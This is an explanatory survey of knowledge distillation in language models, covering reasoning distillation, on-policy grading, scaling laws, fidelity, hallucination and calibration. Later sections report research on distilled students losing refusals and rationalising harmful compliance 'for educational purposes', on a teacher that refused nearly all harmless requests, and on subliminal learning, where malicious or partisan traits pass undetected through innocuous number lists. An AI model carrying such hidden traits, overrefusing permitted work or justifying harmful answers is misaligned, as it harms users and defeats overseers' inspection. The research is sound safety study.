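*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled a reasoning model into six smaller ones, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The developers had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. They checked the answers with fixed rules or had another model compare them with a known answer. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. The developers added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, some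 of which they had used for an earlier model. They then fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on all of this text.

To test whether a small model could learn as much without a teacher, the researchers trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
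| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The students were not trained with reinforcement learning, which might have improved them further. But the comparison leaves out the resources needed to make R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

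R1 may have learned from other models too. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books, and the developers noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not include these answers on purpose.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns from a teacher's answers is trained only on situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would not make, it must continue from a point its training did not cover, and further mistakes become more likely. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write its own answers and the teacher grade them.

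Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, compares training a model to learning chess. A beginner who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions the beginner rarely reaches. A beginner who plays without a coach learns the result of each game, but not which move lost it. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a coach grades every move.

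The grade for each token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose the student wrote a token that it had given a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.01, the grade is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the grade is +0.2. Grading an answer takes the teacher much less computing than writing one.

A grade measures how likely the teacher was to write a token, not whether the token is correct. In one example from the company, a small model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The larger teacher gave poor grades to the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text.

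The average of these grades, with the sign reversed, is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It penalizes omissions less than the loss for soft targets does. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If a student always chose the first, its average penalty would be only ln(1/0.87), or about 0.14. The loss for soft targets would be infinite, because the student would give no probability to tokens that the teacher sometimes uses. Under either measure, a student that can match the teacher perfectly scores best by doing so. Under the reverse divergence, a student that can't will tend to keep the teacher's main answers and drop the rest, and *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes that the method produces sharper, more deterministic models.

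### Results from 2025 and 2026

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teacher-written answers.

| Further training | AIME 2024, average attempt | AIME 2024, at least one of 64 attempts correct | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
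| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the computing. The Qwen team also reported that only distillation increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, which would mean that the student learned to solve new problems and did not only become more consistent. This evidence is thin, because the competition has 30 problems and the increase amounts to one problem.

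Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with its own training service. On-policy distillation raised a model's AIME score from 60% to 70%, and the company estimated that training on more teacher-written answers would have cost 9 to 30 times as much.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it to teach the original model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used about 50 to 100 times less computing overall. Because the two models were the same size and started out identical, the saving came from copying a good strategy instead of having to find one. The student nearly matched the teacher even when it trained on 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem.

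*Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 11.7% to 30.1% after 250 steps with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, with two thirds of the gain in the first 50 steps. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation earlier in training by having the student continue passages from a pretraining collection. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) adapts the method to teachers and students that divide text into tokens differently.

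Developers can use one model as both teacher and student. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the reference solution added to its prompt. The teacher grades the student's attempts, and the student learns to solve the problem without seeing the solution. The new information comes from the solution, so this method, like training with a verifier, depends on something outside the model.

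On-policy distillation can also fail. Thinking Machines Lab called the method's grades "unhackable", in the sense that a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. *SWE-OPD* (2026) describes training two models as programming agents with an approximate loss that considers only a limited number of likely tokens at each position. The Qwen model improved, but GLM-4.5-Air increasingly repeated itself while its loss kept falling, so the low loss was misleading. A different version of the loss did not cause repetition in that model. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it remains unclear when the teacher's grades help and when they do harm.

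### When distillation beats ordinary training

These comparisons all start with a pretrained student. Developers can also use soft targets during pretraining, as Google did for some of its Gemma models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, working mainly at Apple, studied when this is worthwhile in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from soft targets alone, at a temperature of 1, which worked best. The researchers suspect that earlier studies favoured higher temperatures because they repeated their training data.

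Their law predicts a student's test loss to within about 1%. In words, it is the teacher's loss plus a gap, and the gap depends on how well the student can imitate the teacher:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The researchers fitted the other constants to their results. More parameters or more data shrink the gap. The factor G depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student:

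G = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here L₀ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. G increases as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on its loss. The formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, although some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

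| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A suitable teacher exists and the student's training budget is modest | Distillation |
| The developer must train a teacher, but will also use it for other purposes or many students | Possibly distillation |
| The developer must train a teacher for one student only | Ordinary training |
| The student's training budget is very large | Ordinary training, which matches or beats distillation |

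Ordinary training catches up with distillation because distillation does not change what a model of a given size can represent. With enough data, the student can reach the best solution for its size without a teacher, while an imperfectly chosen teacher limits its performance. Larger students need a larger training budget before ordinary training catches up.

The law does not directly cover students such as DeepSeek's, which learned from sampled text. Busbridge and colleagues expect similar patterns for such students but did not test this. They also measured mainly test loss on web text, and that loss is not a good guide to reasoning ability.

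### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the law, the teacher's loss, but raises the second, the gap. Beyond a certain point, the gap grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so the student gets worse. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the right answer consists of four patterns, each with a strength of 1, and the squares of the strengths in any model can add up to at most 2. A small teacher that can represent only two patterns learns both at full strength. Its squared error is 2, with each missing pattern adding 1. A larger teacher learns all four patterns, but the limit holds each to a strength of about 0.71. Its squared error is 0.34.

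If the student can represent only the first two patterns, it learns them at full strength from the small teacher and has a squared error of 2. From the larger teacher, it learns them at 0.71 of full strength, and its squared error rises to 2.17. The larger teacher is better overall, but it is less accurate on these two patterns because it also covers others that the student can't learn.

The researchers saw the same effect in small neural networks, where a mid-sized student first improved and then got worse as they made the teacher larger. Giving a teacher of fixed size more training data had a similar effect, so size alone does not explain the capacity gap. They can't be sure that the explanation from the simple model applies to language models, but the students' probabilities differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

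Strong teachers can still be useful despite the capacity gap. DeepSeek's smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher more than 400 times as large, yet it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A weaker teacher might have produced an even better student, but DeepSeek did not report such a comparison.

### One distillation step and one generation of collapse

Training a student on a teacher's unfiltered samples is the same as one generation of the collapse loop, and rare cases disappear for the same reason.

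Soft targets avoid this loss because they include a rare token's probability even if that token is never drawn. In the experiment without any threes, an extreme example, Hinton's student recovered a missing category from the teacher's small probabilities, whereas in the collapse loop a category missing from the training sample is gone for good. However, soft targets cover only the passages that the developer runs through the teacher. Some developers also save money by storing only the most probable tokens at each position, which cuts off the tail again. Feng and colleagues note that synthetic data for language models currently consists of fixed answers instead of soft targets.

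A student with far fewer parameters than its teacher often can't represent everything the teacher produces, a source of loss that is mostly absent from the collapse loop. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, found that distillation raises precision and lowers recall, first in mixtures of bell curves and then in SmolLM2 language models. Alemohammad and colleagues saw the same exchange of variety for quality in image generators. The lost variety counts as damage in a collapse experiment, but a developer who wants a small model that answers questions well may gladly accept it.

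Checking the teacher's answers against something outside the teacher, as DeepSeek did, keeps many mistakes from reaching the student. This check mostly covers questions with known answers, and it cannot supply anything the teacher never produces. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, which made the data tidier but less varied.

In distillation, the student starts well below the teacher, so it can fail to learn some of what the teacher knows and still end up far better than before. In the collapse loop, by contrast, each model's teacher is usually a little worse than the one before. A distilled student also picks up some of the teacher's errors, and sometimes traits that nobody can see in the training data.

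In on-policy distillation, the teacher also stays fixed, so training keeps correcting the student when it drifts. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, and its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. On average, the answers matched the model's own probabilities exactly. But the company suggests that each small batch differs from the average by chance, so the model changes slightly and is then learning from answers written by a slightly different model.

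*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) likewise separates a fixed, finite distillation procedure from repeated retraining on synthetic data. A developer can turn distillation into repeated retraining by using each student as the next student's teacher. After the first round, no stronger teacher remains to make up for the losses, so the losses build up as they do in model collapse unless the developer adds real data or outside checks.

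## What a student model learns and what it only imitates

A student model can learn a teacher's answers, its method of reaching them, and its style. Suppose the teacher writes out the working for 47 × 86 and gets 4,042. A student that has learned the answer can repeat 4,042. If it has learned the method, it can also multiply numbers that were not in its training data. If it has learned only the style, it writes neat, confident lines of working that may end in the wrong answer.

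### How closely students match their teachers

Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured it separately from accuracy, mostly with image classifiers. In an easy case, where a small network classified handwritten digits, the student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of the test images.

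They then tried a larger network on small photographs in 100 categories. The student had the same design as its teacher, so it could in principle have become a perfect copy. But the two agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 generated images to the student's training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

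The training procedure was largely to blame. In a simplified experiment, a student disagreed with its teacher on about a fifth of the images it was training on. Increasing the training from 300 passes to 5,000 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%. The teacher's own parameters were a perfect solution, but training reached them only if the student started close enough. Training succeeded from a starting point that was 37.5% teacher and 62.5% random numbers, but not from one that was 25% teacher.

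Later results differ on how much fidelity matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when training sets were small, students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation, though none matched perfectly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

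### Why agreement cannot reveal shared errors

Suppose a teacher answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its student gives the same answer as the teacher on 950 of them. If the student copies right and wrong answers equally often, the results are:

| | Student gives the same answer | Student gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right (900) | 855 right | 45 wrong |
| Teacher wrong (100) | 95 wrong | 5, possibly right |

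The student's accuracy is between 85.5% and 86%. A developer who examines only the disagreements will look at 50 questions and miss all 95 shared errors. Agreement doesn't make an answer more trustworthy here, because 855 of the 950 matching answers are right, which is 90%, the same as the teacher's overall accuracy.

The 50 differences may not be spread so evenly. The student's accuracy would be 85% if they all fell on questions the teacher had right, and 95% if they all corrected the teacher's mistakes. Agreement with the teacher is 95% in both cases, so the developer needs known answers or some other outside check to tell them apart.

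Two models can also agree because both are accurate. A model with 95% accuracy and another with 75% must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each teacher with students of other, independently trained teachers. Those students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

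In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training text, mostly conversations users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

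Other measurements gave a different picture:

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correct on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge (13-billion-parameter model) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

*For the first row, the researchers compared ChatGPT with a second answer of its own.*

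In one example, an imitator's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a rater, it favoured the imitators in much the same way.

Narrower imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%. Some of that gain may have come from learning the expected format.

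The imitating models were small by current standards and trained mostly on finished replies, while student models such as DeepSeek's also train on written reasoning.

### Whether students learn to reason

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions by a larger model, with and without the long exploratory reasoning that preceded each solution. They also tried reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The results for a 14-billion-parameter student were:

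| Training data | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Countdown, with reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Countdown involves only simple arithmetic, yet training on it improved the student's results in science and programming. The student had presumably picked up procedures such as checking a result and backtracking from a dead end.

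This transfer depended on the student and on how long it trained. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same mathematics data gained little or got worse, and kept writing long answers. After one pass over the data, the 14-billion-parameter model had improved in mathematics but had gained little in some other areas and got worse in others. Most of those scores recovered over eight passes, so experiments that stop early can make a student look more like an imitator than it is.

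Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked for the teacher's influence sentence by sentence. They gave distilled models new problems, then calculated how likely each of the teacher, the original student and the distilled student was to write each sentence of the answers. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher was much more likely than the original student to write it. These sentences appeared in answers to the new problems, especially near the start, where the models analysed the question and made a plan. In one model, correct answers contained more of them in the early stages than wrong answers did.

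Distillation also made the student write some sentences more often that it and the teacher had been about equally likely to write before. In the smaller models, these sentences were more common in wrong answers, so training on good reasoning can also strengthen a student's bad habits.

What student models learn does not always transfer to problems with a new structure. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested students on what a computer program would have done with a different input. The students did fairly well on longer programs of a familiar kind. When the researchers changed the kind of loop or posed the problem in ordinary language, the gains shrank, and in most cases the students did worse than before training.

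Student models may also copy how much a teacher writes without learning when to write more. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 0.34 for its six students, although the students wrote about as much as R1 overall. It was 0.53 for ordinary chat versions of the students' base models. The students were more accurate than those chat versions, at 90.0% against 85.7%, so they had learned something useful besides length. Most of the chat versions were not the exact models DeepSeek had started from, so the comparison is less direct.

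A student that does adopt its teacher's way of working may pick up a bad habit. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares students of R1, which often jumps between approaches, with students of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which reasons more directly. Each group took on its teacher's pattern. R1's students fit their training text more closely, with a much lower training loss, but did worse on reasoning tests. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a student of an overspecialised science model excelled at the specialist task but got much worse at others, like its teacher.

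Researchers have not settled how much of this is new ability. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* still treats as a central question whether such training teaches reasoning or mainly its surface form.

### Facts the student has no basis for

Learning to reason from a teacher can make a student worse at recalling facts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. After distillation from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA and from 7.2% to 3.9% on SimpleQA. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved by about a point on TriviaQA but dropped from 21.9% to 16.9% on SimpleQA. R1 itself, which DeepSeek had also trained with reinforcement learning, did better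 on both tests than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more hallucinations (made-up or false statements) in R1's students than in comparable chat models. But Ren's group saw their 14-billion-parameter student's score on one hallucination benchmark, HaluEval, improve from 54.7% to 72.8%.

A student can also learn to make claims it has no basis for, even from a teacher that is always right. Suppose the teacher correctly answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", but nothing in the student's earlier training mentioned the place. Training on this answer makes the student more likely to repeat it. Besides memorising the fact, the student may learn to give a plausible answer whenever it has no information.

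*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. The researchers asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on correct answers, changing only the proportion of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did little harm. If they continued until the model had memorised all the training facts, accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of unknown facts it had learned. After full training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had previously answered most reliably, compared with 95.6% when training stopped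 early. The damage extended to unrelated kinds of questions, such as who founded a company.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" largely prevented this. When half of the facts in the training set were unknown, the fully trained model with these replacements answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original answers, it answered every question and got 38.8% right.

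Gekhman's group tested one model on short answers from a database, so the size of the effect in distillation is uncertain. They cite an experiment by Katie Kang and colleagues in which models answered unfamiliar questions the way they had learned to answer unfamiliar training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another follow-up, in which newly learned names became more likely to appear even in irrelevant contexts. Developers who distil from a much stronger teacher have particular reason to check which facts the student already knows, because the teacher's answers will contain many it doesn't know.

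### Confidence copied from the teacher

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it labels "90% sure" are correct. In the example of the 1,000 questions, a teacher that labels every answer "90% sure" is well calibrated on average. A student that copies this label along with the answers is overconfident, because at most 86% of its answers are correct.

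Students can also inherit overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% on multiple-choice mathematics problems but got only 44.7% right. A student trained on its probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small network to predict answers from the teacher's internal activity. A second student, trained on that network's better-calibrated probabilities, had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence scores in the training data determined the pattern of confidence a student learned, including on questions outside the training subject.

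The problem is worse when the teacher is given the correct solution, as in some kinds of on-policy distillation. The solution justifies the teacher's certainty, but the student learns to express the same certainty without having the solution.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions before and after distillation. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, and its average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%. They blame distillation for severe overconfidence, but the model was already overconfident, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points.

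The remedy changes the stated confidence but not the reasoning. If the student solves a problem in three of eight attempts, the training program replaces its stated confidence with 37.5%. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, but confidence fell to 38.2%, which was now too low. With another distillation method, the same change brought confidence to within about three percentage points of accuracy.

Good calibration in single answers may not carry over to agents, which take many steps to complete a task. A small student's mistakes can lead it into situations the teacher would have avoided. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether calibration transfers to smaller agents.

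### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it corrects more of the teacher's mistakes than it adds. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, a student with the same design as its teacher was more accurate than the teacher when it had few images to learn from. As the researchers added images, the student matched the teacher more closely and lost part of that lead. When the teacher was an ensemble, which made it much more accurate than a single network, closer agreement generally made the student more accurate.

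A student model can improve on its teacher by learning the teacher's reliable patterns without its random errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that this can happen in linear regression. In one case, the student matches the teacher on the strong patterns in the data. On the weak patterns, the teacher's error from noise is 1/2 and the student's is 2δ², where a smaller δ means the student has fitted less of the noise. Ignoring small remaining terms, the student has the lower error if δ is below 0.5. Stopping training early keeps δ near zero.

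A student model's advantage over its teacher can disappear with more training. Busbridge and colleagues found that students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when distillation data was limited. With enough data, the students' test loss rose again until it matched their teachers'.

A weak teacher can still help a student model in pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distillation from a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher made a student's perplexity 0.3% worse on the kind of text it trained on, but 1.6% better on other, high-quality text. Stronger teachers worked best when the researchers gave the teachers' predictions more weight.

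If a student is already stronger than its teacher, copying the teacher directly tends to make the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this by comparing two weak models, one of which is better at the desired skill. It applies the difference between them to the student's own base model and uses the result as the teacher. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) also builds the teacher from the student model. Three of four students beat their teachers in both mathematics and programming, with scores such as 36.2 against 35.3 and 59.3 against 57.2. The fourth tied in mathematics and scored slightly lower in programming.

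### Whether refusals survive distillation

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. Student models can learn this behavior when the teacher's replies include it. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT. The models produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's replies, because they learned to decline in a similar way.

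Reasoning students are trained mostly on mathematics and programming data, which contain few requests that a model should refuse. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with chat versions of the same models. On prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the chat versions scored 80% for safety and the distilled models scored 20%. The distilled models were about as toxic as the chat versions but did worse on stereotyping.

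The experiment by Ren and colleagues helps explain the loss of refusals, because it compared students trained on the same mathematics questions and final solutions, with and without the long reasoning. Students trained with the reasoning complied with harmful requests much more often. They often began with a warning, then justified answering anyway, for example "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67.3% of their responses, compared with 31.0% for students trained without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the students had learned to persist through obstacles and treated the refusal as another one.

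In other subjects too, a safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student trained on a medical model's answers gave unsafe replies more often than either its teacher or its own base model. *DART* (2026) reports a student that learned to reason about when demographic differences matter but did not learn the teacher's unstated limits on harmful output.

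Developers can distil safety behaviour, with partial success. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers seven teachers and six students trained on the teachers' reasoning about safety. The students learned this reasoning but remained less safe than their teachers and kept some unsafe behaviour from their base models. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Students trained by on-policy distillation learned its safety behaviour but still answered the harmless requests normally.

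## How hidden traits pass from teacher to student

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from text with no visible connection to that trait. The styles, methods and bad habits that students picked up in the previous section, by contrast, were visible in their teachers' text. For example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained only on those lists starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

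### The experiment step by step

Cloud's group used a procedure that most later studies have followed:

1. Take a model and give a copy of it some trait. The simplest way is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Fine-tuning the copy also works. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more three-digit numbers to follow "378, 232, 489, 550". Cloud's group also used computer code and written reasoning.
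3. Discard every answer that refers to the trait or has the wrong format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student neutral questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?"

As a control, the researchers trained a second student on numbers from a teacher without the trait. If only the first student changes its favourite animal, training on numbers in general can't be the cause.

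In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on models anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud's group used. Each student trained on 10,000 number lists. The animal results broadly matched the original ones, and some new traits passed on even more strongly. When asked about politicians, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a pro-Trump teacher, compared with about 0.06% for a control student.

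Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make a teacher malicious and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. Live Science used one such answer from the original study as a headline: *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026).

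Inspecting the lists does not reveal the trait. Cloud's group asked language models to judge the data, and also put examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, but neither method identified the trait (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

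A difference too small to see in one list can add up over thousands of lists. Suppose the owl prompt makes a teacher write odd numbers 52% of the time instead of 50%. Each number adds only 0.0008, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds that the teacher had the owl prompt. Over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, the total is 80, or odds of more than 10³⁴ to 1. Training adds up many small changes to the student in much the same way.

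### Learning digits from random noise

Cloud's group also demonstrated the effect in a network that does not process language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A small network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits through training that uses only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs also change, because they depend on the same earlier layers.

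The student starts from the same random weights (the network's parameters) as the teacher did. It trains only on images of random noise and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs. Its training data includes no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's answers to digits.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

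Noise images have no content that a filter could remove, so the student must have learned about digits through the weights that its digit outputs and extra outputs share.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud's group proved, in only a few lines, a theorem that explains the digit result, at least for the first step of training.

The teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step v, to θ₀ + v. For a given input, the matrix J contains how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The step changes the teacher's outputs by approximately Jv.

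The student is still at θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by Jv. Suppose training minimises half the squared difference. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

Δ = ηJᵀ(Jv) = ηJᵀJv

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply Δ and v weight by weight and add up the results. This sum is called the inner product, and it is positive if the two steps point at least partly the same way:

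v · Δ = η(vᵀJᵀJv) = η|Jv|²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if Jv is zero, which means the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for this input. The argument holds for inputs on any topic.

The student also moves towards the trait. Suppose the teacher's step v came from gradient descent on a loss L that falls as the teacher shows the trait more strongly, so that v = −ε∇L. Then the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)|Jv|², which is negative or zero. For example, when L is the error on digits, imitating the teacher on random noise lowers that error.

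Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a controls its preference for owls. The teacher's a has risen by 1, so v = (1, 0). On some number prompt, the model's output is a + 2b, so J = (1, 2) and the teacher's output has risen by 1. With η = 0.1, the student's first step is (0.1, 0.2). This step raises a, though it raises b more.

If training continues on this prompt alone, the student stops at (0.2, 0.4), where its output matches the teacher's exactly and it has acquired a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls. If a second prompt gives the output a − 2b, the student can match the teacher on both prompts only at (1, 0), the teacher's full change. More varied prompts can therefore transfer more of the trait, even if none of them is about owls.

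A student with different starting weights has a different matrix from the teacher's, so the two no longer combine into a square. If the student's output on the first prompt were −a + 2b, imitating the same rise of 1 would change its weights by (−0.1, 0.2), moving it away from owls.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change. A larger change in the teacher gives a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of that change the student recovers.

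Kitkana and Arora checked the alignment throughout the digit experiment. In 78% of the steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the student towards recognising digits. The alignment was very weak on average, with a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed the helpful part of every step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before but recognised only 10% of the digits. They left the harmful parts in place, which may account for some of the drop.

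The theorem also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas most language-model students learn from sampled text. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, compared the two in a simplified set-up. They created the teacher's trait by adding a fixed vector, v, to the model's internal activity, and the student could change only a corresponding vector of its own. The student recovered v almost exactly from a few hundred number lists when it was trained on the teacher's soft targets, but fell well short even after tens of thousands when it was trained on sampled numbers.

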